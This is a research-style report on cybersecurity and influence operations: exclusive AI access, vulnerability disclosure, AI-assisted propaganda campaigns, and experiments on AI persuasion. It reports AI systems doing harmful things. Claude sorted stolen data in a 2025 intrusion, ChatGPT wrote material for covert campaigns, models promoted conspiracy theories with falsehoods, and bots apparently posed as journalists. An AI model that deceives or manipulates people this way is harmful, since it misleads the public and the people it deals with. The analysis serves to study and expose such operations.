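A month later Anthropic went further than the plan the White House had opposed. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, after consulting the US government. Each organisation first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes two months of lobbying by organisations that wanted to join.

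On 12 June the government showed that it could overrule Anthropic by ordering it to cut off every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, from the newer Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. The suspension frustrated security companies that had been counting on the models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). With the government's approval, Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's strongest models.

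Anthropic did not have exclusive control for long. Sceptics cited in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and AISI's results on The Last Ones partly support them. But for a few weeks Anthropic alone knew of thousands of unrepaired flaws in software that almost everyone uses. It chose to report them, but no outside body could have made it do so, or would necessarily have known if it had kept some back.

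### Patch first or strike first

Most countries run the same operating systems, browsers and network equipment, so a flaw in a rival's computers is usually in one's own as well. Whoever finds it can either keep it secret and use it, or tell the maker, who can then repair it for everybody.

Project Glasswing is the best evidence that a lead can favour defence. Its first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months. Fixing a flaw stops all attackers from using it, including those who would have found it later. Many partners now also use the model, Mythos Preview, to check new software before releasing it. Repairs to shared software also protect people whom Anthropic excluded. For example, a Chinese company barred from Mythos Preview benefits when the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw in Linux, as long as the company installs the update.

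The main counterargument is that finding flaws has become much faster than fixing them. Somebody has to confirm each flaw, write a fix and install it on every affected machine, which Anthropic now describes as the bottleneck. An attacker needs only one machine that nobody has updated. Three security organisations concluded in a joint report, cited by CyberScoop, that defenders are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term. The NCSC wants organisations to fix flaws within hours, but some old systems cannot be fixed at all.

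Exclusive control gives a state even more reason to exploit a software flaw instead of reporting it. A state that keeps a flaw secret normally risks a rival finding the same flaw and using it against the state's own banks and hospitals. That risk is much smaller if no rival has a comparable model, so the state has less selfish reason to tell the software's maker. The risk returns when others catch up, which has recently taken open-weight models four to seven months, depending on the estimate. A hostile state could exploit a flaw for most of that time and report it shortly before rivals could find it.

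A monopolist's victims would also be unable to test their own networks with the attacker's model, which would otherwise be their cheapest defence and would cost about as much as an attack.

Some defences do not require AI as advanced as the attacker's. Organisations can disconnect systems that don't need to be online, watch for intruders and keep backups. Idaho National Laboratory points out that the operators most exposed to sabotage, such as energy and water companies, have strong commercial reasons to stay connected, so they may not take these steps in time. Using a secret flaw also tends to reveal it, and a target that identifies the attacker may retaliate.

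Many victims are easy to attack without exclusive access to the best AI. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports that Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, blames the expected rise in attacks on weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for years and that AI can now find at scale. Ordinary attackers can exploit these weaknesses with commercial or open-weight models. Exclusive access matters more against well-defended targets, such as a rival's armed forces or largest banks, where the best model might succeed when the second-best fails.

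Exclusive control probably favours attack in the first months, when the holder knows of flaws that nobody has repaired. If the holder shares what it finds, defenders gain more as the repairs spread. Anthropic had good reasons to share because its customers would have been among the victims, but a government preparing for war with a rival would have weaker reasons.

It is unclear how long a holder could keep up an attack. The Zero Energy runs lasted hours, but serious espionage can last months. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) suggests that AI able to automate campaigns of that length could arrive within years if progress continues at its past rate.

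### What stolen access is good for

Breaking into other people's systems would also help a single power spread disinformation and manipulate markets. In the 2025 operation, Claude searched a technology company's databases, picked out proprietary information and sorted it by its value as intelligence. Reading a large stolen archive used to take many analysts, so spies could easily miss useful material, but a model can read all of it. Anthropic's account does not mention anyone using the data for propaganda or trading, so what follows is inference.

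Genuine private documents are valuable to an influence operation because the victim cannot honestly deny them. The operators can release the embarrassing ones at a convenient moment and add a few forgeries, which are harder to spot among real documents. They can also learn from stolen messages which arguments divide a government or a party, and publish from a real person's account instead of a fake one.

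For a trader, the most useful documents are unpublished company results, merger plans and central bank decisions. Buying shares using a stolen profit forecast could be very profitable and is illegal in most major markets, though it would not count as market manipulation. Access to a company's website or press office would also allow manipulation, because investors would have good reason to believe a false announcement that came from there.

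## What AI has done in documented influence campaigns

Influence operations leave a better public record than secret break-ins because they only work if people see them. Investigators can find the articles, accounts and videos and check how the public responded. AI companies can also see part of the preparation when operators use their services. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI's reports contain much of the public evidence on how operators use AI.

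In these cases, operators have used AI at every stage of their work. But the operations that spread furthest did so mostly through journalists, officials and schools the operators had deceived.

### The stages of an influence operation

Operators start by choosing an audience that can affect whatever they want to change. They usually also look for a grievance those people already have, since inflaming an old quarrel is easier than starting a new one. AI can speed this up by summarising the press in a language the operators don't read, or by sorting politicians and commentators by their views.

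Next they need content, such as posts, articles, images, forged letters or audio recordings. Language models are most obviously useful here, because they write fluently in many languages and clumsy language can reveal that an operator is foreign. The website of the International Burke Institute, the Russian front with the flattering sovereignty index, called Germany's former "traffic-light coalition" government "the Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light. OpenAI concluded that the phrase was probably a machine translation from a Slavic language.

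Readers pay attention to who is speaking, so operators build false identities. The simplest is a social media account with an invented name, a photograph and a short biography. A more ambitious one is an institution, such as the Burke Institute. Its list of affiliates included at least three current and former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Brandt writes in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that none of them had heard of the institute.

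Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations at OpenAI, said in 2024 that AI helped operators produce more content and translate it better but did not solve the problem of getting it in front of people, according to KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*. Operators can post the content from their own accounts, but new accounts have few followers. They can also buy advertisements, pay influencers or persuade a real newspaper to publish it.

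Finally, operators measure their results, both to improve and to report to whoever is paying them. Likes and views can come from other fake accounts, so the numbers are easy to inflate, and the people who write the reports want to look successful.

### The Breakout Scale

Nimmo devised the Breakout Scale in 2020 for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, before he joined OpenAI. It rates an operation by how far its content has travelled beyond the accounts that the operators control:

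1. The content stays on one platform and nobody else picks it up.
2. The content appears on several platforms but nobody picks it up, or real users pick it up on a single platform.
3. The content appears on several platforms and real users pick it up on more than one.
4. Mainstream media carry it.
5. Prominent people, such as politicians or celebrities, repeat it or respond to it.
6. It leads to a change of policy or some other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

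The scale does not measure whether anyone changed their mind. An article in a newspaper with few readers can count as category four, while a video that a million people watch on one platform may stay in category two. A single remark by a politician can lift an operation to category five. The ratings are useful for comparing how operations spread, but are a poor measure of harm.

Few of the campaigns that OpenAI tracks rise above category one or two, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026). The two that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 were exceptions.

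### A research centre run from Russia

The Social Research Center, the fake research organisation in Latin America, was part of a larger operation that OpenAI named Dark Clark. The name comes from Mia Clark, an invented person whom operators in Russia appeared to use to control the centre. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, so the operators used VPNs, which hide a user's location.

The centre claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. According to Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, the operators used Mia Clark's name to hire, pay and direct researchers, who interviewed experts and wrote reports. OpenAI identified more than 60 articles that the centre had published, many of them original research. A respectable archive like this could later make a few slanted claims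 more credible.

AI did very little of the centre's research. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports on their activities for an unnamed superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to make campaign material. The reports discussed pay scales and hiring and firing decisions, so OpenAI concluded that the Russian group probably controlled the centre rather than just watching it.

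The widest-reaching part of the operation was a hoax on schools. In May 2026, by their own account, the operators set up an email address that seemed to belong to the education authority for Lima, Peru. They told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. According to WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Peruvian outlet Extra reported that one such event took place. A Polish news report on it led a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest banning professed Bandera supporters from entering Poland.

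This hoax worked because it produced a real event. A Peruvian school had honoured Bandera, so journalists could report it accurately without knowing who had asked the school to do it. The hoax needed almost no AI, since anyone with decent Spanish could have written the email.

The operators tried similar things in Ecuador, where they claimed to have used another forged address to persuade schools to hold ceremonies pledging loyalty to President Daniel Noboa and to Erik Prince, the former head of the private military company Blackwater. Glavcom's *Від фальшивих листів до аудіофейків* notes that OpenAI found matching reports in the Ecuadorian media and a denial from the education ministry. In March the group spread a fake recording of the Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians, and a TikTok video falsely claimed that Ecuador's government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight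 for Ukraine.

During anti-government protests in Bolivia in May, the group released a fake recording of a state water company employee claiming that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny it publicly. Operators used ChatGPT to write scripts for some of the recordings. Scriptwriting is probably where AI mattered most to the content, because a frightening rumour is most useful during a crisis and AI shortens the time it takes to produce one.

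OpenAI rated Dark Clark category five, its first at that level. The rating calls for some caution because the company's knowledge of the campaign comes largely from the operators' own reports. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, the operators had asked ChatGPT to find incidents in the target countries that they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them. OpenAI could not corroborate all their claims. It matched some to press stories and official denials, but a matching story shows that the incident happened and is weaker evidence that the operators caused it. An official denial likewise shows that a false claim spread widely enough to worry somebody, but not that people believed it.

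It is also unclear who employed the operators. OpenAI did not attribute the operation to any Russian agency, but it noted that the operators asked ChatGPT about Politology, an organisation descended from the network of the late Wagner Group leader Yevgeny Prigozhin, far more often than about any other Russian organisation. Lautman adds that Russia's foreign intelligence service has reportedly taken over that network. The operators may have worked for Politology, but they could also have been researching a competitor.

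### Seven invented journalists

The second operation, which OpenAI named Bogus Bylines, came from accounts in Iran whose users wrote mostly in Persian. OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a business running a campaign for hire, but could not identify the business. Hindustan Times' *Iranian operatives used AI to plant fake stories in US media* stresses that the findings do not establish that the Iranian government directed the operation.

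The operators invented seven journalists, supposedly from the United States and other Western countries, and offered articles under their names to small and medium-sized publications. Most of the articles were about the conflict between the United States and Iran. The operators used ChatGPT to help with the content and prepare it for distribution. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT is already being weaponized to publish war propaganda in US newsrooms*, they asked it to compare each English draft with a publication's submission requirements and suggest changes. After approving the changes, they asked it for an email to the editor. ChatGPT also wrote a biography for one of the invented journalists.

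Roughly a dozen outlets published or republished almost 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026. They included LA Progressive and the London-based Middle East Monitor, which published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors. Middle East Monitor has nearly two million Facebook followers, but follower counts overstate the likely readership because most followers of a page never see most of its posts. Johnson writes that the articles often drew few comments or reactions.

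The outlets were also deceived to different degrees. One of the invented journalists posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where anyone can post without editorial review. The Port St. Joe Star, a Florida newspaper, received its article through PeaceVoice, a service that supplies commentary to newspapers. The publisher did not check the author's identity because the paper had worked with PeaceVoice for years. Deceiving one trusted supplier could therefore place an article in any newspaper that relied on that supplier.

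An editor might have exposed at least one author with a one-minute check that required no special software. Ervin B. Hoskins presented himself as an American freelance writer, but Instagram's transparency page showed that his account was based in Iran, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports.

After some articles appeared, the operators had ChatGPT write social media comments that seemed to come from readers, but these attracted few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rated the articles category four and the comments category two, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*. The same people used the same AI to push similar messages in both, and the main difference was that the articles appeared in publications with their own readers.

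Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russians used AI as "a shortcut" and that it helped to get them caught. He said it was more than a shortcut for the Iranians, because it helped them write English that legitimate outlets would publish, which would have been much harder for an Iranian operation a few years earlier. If he is right, AI helped the Iranians reach readers as well as save labour, although editors still had to accept the articles.

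### Campaigns that few people noticed

In June 2026 OpenAI exposed two campaigns that very probably came from China and had little success. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) calls one of them "Data Center Bandwagon". The campaign's operators wrote their instructions in Chinese and asked for social media posts in English and Chinese. Some posts opposed building data centres in the United States, and the campaign also targeted Chinese people living abroad.

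The other campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", generated comments and images that portrayed American tariffs as an attempt to dominate technological competition. The operators told ChatGPT to show only President Trump and leave out China's leader, Xi Jinping. A connected network of accounts falsely claimed that someone had compromised ChatGPT's user data. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* rates the activity as category one. Most of the posts investigators found had little or no visible engagement.

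OpenAI has a commercial interest in both subjects, because it needs data centres and the second campaign attacked it by name. Its findings may still be true, but that interest makes the campaigns sound more important than their reach justifies. Many Americans oppose data centres for their own reasons, such as electricity prices, and posts that hardly anyone read cannot explain that opposition.

Graphika, an American company that analyses online networks, found another weak campaign in 2025. Eleven websites and 16 related social media accounts posed as independent outlets while republishing material from CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster. Their operators probably used AI to translate and summarise CGTN's articles, which hid the source and spared them from writing new ones. AI helped produce and disguise the articles, but readable articles alone do not bring an audience to an unknown website,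 and the accounts drew little engagement.

Chinese operators did better when they used other people's outlets. In February 2025 OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* described an operation that got Latin American media to publish long articles criticising the United States, possibly by paying for at least some of them. The operation reached category four, while its social media posts attacking Cai Xia, a Chinese dissident, drew minimal engagement. The Iranian articles and comments differed in the same way.

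An earlier Iranian campaign used its own websites. In August 2024, OpenAI banned accounts that were writing for five sites posing as American news outlets, some conservative and some progressive. One story claimed that Donald Trump was preparing to declare himself king. Most of the campaign's social media posts got few or no likes, shares or comments, according to Engadget's *OpenAI shut down an Iranian influence op that used ChatGPT*, and OpenAI rated it category two. The later campaign with the invented journalists used a clearly better method, though nobody has shown that the same people ran both.

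### Face-swapped videos and a sales pitch

Storm-1516 is Microsoft's name for a Russian group that specialises in staged videos, often of a supposed whistleblower accusing a Western politician of wrongdoing. Fake news sites and influencers then spread the videos. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the group circulated face-swapped videos, in which AI puts one person's face on another's body. One drew about 857,000 views in a day.

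This is far more attention than the Chinese campaigns got, which suggests that fake content does not always need a newspaper to spread. But a view may last only a few seconds or come from an automated account, and many viewers may have recognised a fake. The group had used hired actors before, so AI face-swapping mostly gave it a cheaper way to make a kind of video it already knew how to distribute.

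GoLaxy, a Chinese company, appears to have offered a much more ambitious system, according to internal documents that researchers at Vanderbilt University obtained and The New York Times reported on in August 2025. The documents described a system that collected social media data, built psychological profiles and generated messages to suit each person. They also indicated that the company had gathered data on at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other prominent Americans.

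The only activity in the documents that had plausibly happened was the gathering of data on Americans, which belongs to the first stage of an operation, choosing an audience. The documents did not show that GoLaxy had run a campaign in the United States, so there is no reach to measure. GoLaxy denied having built a network of bots or done psychological profiling. Companies that sell such systems also have reason to exaggerate to customers, who usually cannot test the claims. The documents are therefore better evidence of what Chinese buyers may want than of what anyone can do.

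### American, Israeli and commercial operators

Most of the influence operations that American companies expose come from Russia, China and Iran, but Western governments run them too. *Unheard Voice* (2022), by Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, examined fake accounts that had promoted American interests in the Middle East and Central Asia for almost five years. Some used AI-generated portraits as part of their false identities. Most of the posts received a handful of likes or shares at most, and only 19 per cent of the accounts had more than 1,000 followers. Meta later linked the network to people associated with the US military.

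STOIC, an Israeli political marketing company, used ChatGPT to write and edit articles and comments and to create fake personas that posted them on Instagram, Facebook and X. Some of its activity concerned elections in India. Meta banned the company and sent it a cease-and-desist letter. STOIC was one of five operations in OpenAI's first report on such operations, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024). OpenAI found that its tools had not brought any of the five a meaningfully larger audience.

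In October 2025, the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, made a stronger accusation against Israel. It described more than 50 fake accounts on X that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. The operators used AI to make some of their content, including a fake video of the bombing of Tehran's Evin Prison, which they posted while Israel was striking the prison. Some news outlets repeated the video. Citizen Lab considered an Israeli government agency, or a contractor under its close supervision, the most likely operator, but this is an inference that relies heavily on the timing of the posts. Some posts got tens of thousands of views, although genuine engagement with the network seemed limited.

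Commercial operators work for anyone who pays. In 2025 OpenAI attributed one spam operation to a marketing company in the Philippines, according to GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). If such companies can run a convincing campaign with commercial AI, a government can hire one instead of using its own specialists, and investigators will find it harder to prove its involvement.

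The AI industry itself faces an accusation of this kind. The Wire by Acutus, a news site, has published many articles that argue for the industry and attack its critics. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, received an email from a reporter there called Michael Chen, who asked loaded questions and offered only a written interview. Calvin forwarded it to Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, an AI safety non-profit. Johnston ran the material through an AI detection tool and concluded that AI had written the email and nearly every article on the site, and that the reporter did not exist.

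Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* reports that a news site had published nearly 100 articles containing real quotations gathered by bots posing as journalists. Johnston linked the site to a super PAC backed by the AI industry. Super PACs are American political funds that can raise and spend unlimited amounts.

The evidence that the site approached real people under an invented name is fairly strong, since Calvin had the email. The claim that AI wrote nearly everything is plausible but depends partly on a detection tool, and such tools make mistakes. The evidence about who was behind the site is weakest. Landymore's *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists* calls the links to OpenAI circumstantial, and OpenAI had not answered Landymore's questions when the article appeared. Johnston's organisation is a critic of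 OpenAI, so it had a reason to look for such a connection, although that does not affect whether the email was real.

Neither article reports the site's readership, so its reach is unknown. The case still matters because AI did work for which the Russian research centre had hired people. The centre's staff interviewed experts who might have refused to talk to a Russian agent, while Acutus apparently used software to get its interviews. A future operation could combine a respectable front like the centre's with automated staff, leaving no salaries to pay and no employees who might expose it.

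### Where the reach came from

OpenAI concluded from the 30 influence operations it has exposed that those placing material in real media outlets tend to reach more people than those relying on fake social media accounts. This is probably because a newspaper already has readers who trust it.

Part of the pattern follows from the Breakout Scale, which puts an operation in category four as soon as mainstream media carry its content, however few people read it. Skill could explain some of the rest, since operators who can write a convincing article may be better at everything else. The Iranian and Chinese cases weaken the skill explanation because the same operators failed on social media and succeeded with articles. They do not remove the effect of the scale's definition, and there is very little information on how many people read the articles.

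AI mostly made existing methods cheaper. The schools hoax, the front organisation and the invented foreign correspondent all predate language models. Operators used AI in place of translators, editors and office staff. In May 2024, Nimmo said that none of the operations OpenAI had disrupted by then used only AI-generated content. The biggest gains in reach came from people with something AI could not supply, such as a headteacher's authority to hold an event or an editor's access to readers.

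This limits what a better model would add. A single power with the best AI could write more convincing pitches, study each editor's taste and run hundreds of fronts instead of one. But editors who received hundreds of such pitches would probably start checking their authors, and the advantage would also shrink if publishers dealt only with people they had met. A more capable model would matter much more if AI were unusually persuasive in conversation, because it would then need fewer intermediaries.

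### What takedowns catch and what they miss

In a takedown, a company removes an influence operation's accounts from its service. AI companies usually ban the users, and may also publish their findings and inform the authorities. A ban is a modest inconvenience because the operators can open new accounts. Publicity probably does more damage. After OpenAI's report on the invented journalists, some outlets deleted articles and PeaceVoice tightened its rules on AI.

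Using a commercial chatbot can also expose parts of an operation that involve no AI. The Russian operators of Dark Clark described their hoaxes, pay scales and staffing decisions to ChatGPT, where OpenAI could read them. In the Burke Institute case, investigators started with a few promotional posts and found the website, the copied scholarship and about a dozen Telegram channels, generally with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put that operation at the lower end of category three.

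Banning an account may affect only a small part of an operation. In February 2026, OpenAI described a Chinese operation against critics of the government that involved hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese AI models running locally. OpenAI had evidence of only one ChatGPT account in the operation. Its user had asked for help with a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese prime minister. ChatGPT refused, which may have delayed the operators, but CyberScoop reports that the user returned weeks later with requests indicating that the campaign had gone ahead anyway.

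Operators also switch between models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a banned operation, probably Russian, that returned and used ChatGPT to write instructions apparently meant for other companies' video generators. OpenAI could ban the operation's accounts again but could not see the videos being made.

The public record probably overrepresents careless operators. Nimmo said in 2025 that OpenAI had disrupted most of the operations in one of its reports at an early stage, so their small audiences may reflect early detection as much as the weakness of AI propaganda. Even a government with its own model would have to publish something, and platforms and journalists might still notice its fake accounts or articles.

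The errors run in both directions. Companies have an incentive to publicise their most striking finds, and Dark Clark's category five depends partly on the boasts of people who wanted to impress their superiors. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* notes that internal reports in these operations appeared to inflate results with misleading calculations. We can learn from thirty exposed operations which methods spread further, but not how many other operations escaped detection.

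There are also fewer official investigators, since the US government has closed its Foreign Malign Influence Center, which analysed foreign influence campaigns for the intelligence agencies. An American company that found its own government running a covert campaign would have to decide whether to expose a regulator that might also be a customer.

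## Whether AI can change minds outside experiments

AI did little of the persuading in the campaigns that OpenAI exposed. In experiments, however, it has become very good at changing people's opinions through conversation. If it could do the same in everyday life, a single power could use it to persuade people directly.

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgement by deceiving them. A chatbot whose owner tells it only to be convincing can fall between the two without anyone intending it. It may make dozens of factual claims in a few minutes, some of them false, and few people will check them all.

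### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, participants first rate how strongly they agree with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign them either to a conversation in which a person or a chatbot argues for the statement, or to a control conversation in which a chatbot talks about something unrelated to politics. Afterward, everyone rates the statement again.

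The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, adjusted for their starting ratings. If both groups start at the same average, and the first group finishes at 58 and the control group at 50, the effect is 8 percentage points. The researchers need the control group because people may give slightly different answers when they rate the same statement twice.

An average effect of 8 points could come from everyone moving a little or a few people moving a lot, so it doesn't mean that 8 people in 100 changed sides. Some researchers instead measure the share of people who support a policy and report the change in percentage points, so their figures are not directly comparable with average effects.

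### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with increasingly skilled human persuaders. It reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, each participant discussed one of ten British policy questions by text, for a median of 14 minutes. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

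The table shows, in percentage points, how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control conversation, and how much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
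| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy questions, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Those who came back for coaching practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, too little to distinguish from chance.

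Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent in the human groups.

The gap closed only when the researchers held the AI to roughly the length and speed of the coached debaters' replies. The AI's normal replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. Under these limits, the difference between the AI and the debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way. The AI also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 37 without the limits.

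This suggests that AI won mostly because it wrote more. Its lead may be much smaller where messages must be short, as in phone texts or social media replies, and perhaps in speech, where listeners can't take in 300 words at a glance. But even the slowed-down AI matched champion debaters, and its owner could run thousands of copies at once.

The rules of the experiment also made persuasion harder for the humans than it would be in a real campaign, because they couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply. A canvasser with a file of good answers might have done better.

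The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, for which the firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence. People probably give away a small windfall more easily than their own savings, so this is weak evidence about large donations or votes.

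### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026 the researchers surveyed the participants again. The 2,782 people who rated the policy questions a second time did so a median of ten months after the conversation. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations.

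Other studies also found that the effects of talking to an AI decline steeply. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), a five-minute chat made American Democrats feel warmer towards Republicans, but most of the effect was gone within a week.

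Remarkably, a quarter of an hour with a chatbot still had a measurable effect ten months later. But an operator who wanted to swing a vote would have to reach people shortly before it, or reach them repeatedly. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

### What makes a model persuasive

The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues is probably the best evidence on why some models persuade better than others. In it, 76,977 British participants talked with 19 models about 707 political positions. The researchers compared models of different sizes and varied the models' instructions, training and information about the user.

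Model size had a modest effect on persuasion. The researchers estimated that a model trained with ten times as much computing power as the best models of the time would gain 1.6 points, on top of an effect of 10.6, and one trained with a hundred times as much would gain 3.2. Post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had post-trained them differently.

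The researchers also did their own post-training, using a second model to predict how far each possible reply would shift the user's opinion. The chatbot then sent the reply with the largest predicted shift. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of two open-source models. It added much less to commercial models, perhaps because their possible replies were too similar for the choice to matter.

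Instructions also affected how persuasive a chatbot was. When the researchers simply told it to be as persuasive as possible, it moved people by 8.3 points. When they told it to concentrate on facts and evidence, it moved them by 10.6 points. Telling it to appeal to people's moral values, or to listen and draw out their experiences, worked less well than the simple instruction.

Personal targeting added 0.4 points on average and never more than one point, even when the model was given the user's age, gender, politics and reasons for holding an opinion. If that is typical, the psychological profiles described in GoLaxy's documents would do little to make a message more persuasive, although they might help an operator choose whom to contact.

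The more persuasive models were also less accurate. Across all the models, 81 per cent of claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, but when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, its accuracy fell from 78 to 62 per cent. They estimated that combining all the most persuasive methods would produce an effect of 15.9 points, with 30 per cent of the claims inaccurate.

The falsehoods do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. The number of claims did affect how persuasive a model was, and a model that makes more claims seems to get more of them wrong. In the 2026 experiments, participants were almost no more likely to think their partner had lied when more of its claims were false.

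False claims add more to a model's persuasiveness when few facts support its position. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Models told to use only accurate information were far worse at promoting the theories, probably because a false conspiracy theory has few true facts behind it, whereas most policy questions have some on both sides. Later corrections could reverse the increase in belief.

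### What exclusive control would add

These results weaken the case that one power could monopolize AI persuasion. The estimated gain in persuasiveness from ten times the computing power is smaller than the gain from good post-training, which rivals can copy. With the scoring method, a small open-source model with 8 billion parameters became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method used a version of GPT-4o to score the small model's replies, but open-weight models have long since surpassed GPT-4o, so a government would not need an American company's model to repeat the exercise.

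Data on which conversations changed people's minds may be scarcer. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train the scoring model. At nine minutes each and £12 an hour, the rate in the 2026 experiments, the participants' time would cost only about £100,000. Hackenburg and colleagues have withheld most of their later transcripts, partly because other people could use them to train persuasive models. This may slow a small group, but a state could easily pay to collect its own data.

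Having the best model could still give some advantage. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested how well seven commercial models persuaded people on two American policies, a higher minimum wage and cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. Across 19,145 participants, Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least. In the tuition experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 raised the share of supporters by 22.4 points and Grok 4 by 18.8. A real campaign video raised it by 13.5, but the video lasted a minute at most, so the chatbots had more time to persuade people.

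Chen and colleagues also found that telling models to concentrate on facts did not help every model. It cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7, so the method from the 2025 study may not transfer from one model to another. An owner who knows its model well might have an advantage over customers, who would need time to learn what works.

Even so, customers could buy access to all seven models, and in the first experiment every chatbot agreed to argue for its assigned position. Cyber safeguards block customers from using much of a model's hacking ability, but customers can apparently use most of its ability to argue about ordinary politics. Restrictions matter more for blatant falsehoods. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories. Its owner could remove that restriction, but others could run an open-weight model that doesn't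 refuse.

The 4.6-point lead is over debaters working without AI. A political party using last year's commercial model would trail an opponent with the best model by much less. Even if everyone could buy the best model, its seller could still influence a contest. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a supplier could tilt a contest by deciding which positions its model will argue for.

An important reason to doubt these conclusions is that developers have since replaced the models tested, and a much more capable model might find ways to persuade people other than giving them facts. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks we understand AI's persuasive ability much less well than its ability in mathematics or hacking. Linch's definition of persuasion includes building relationships, capturing attention and founding new ideologies, and a 14-minute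 chat about policy tests hardly any of these.

### Getting people to listen

Everyone in these experiments was a paid volunteer. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls this "easy-mode persuasion" because the participants had already agreed to pay attention, whereas a canvasser on a doorstep has to earn it. Simon similarly argues that being persuasive is easier than getting somebody's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still.

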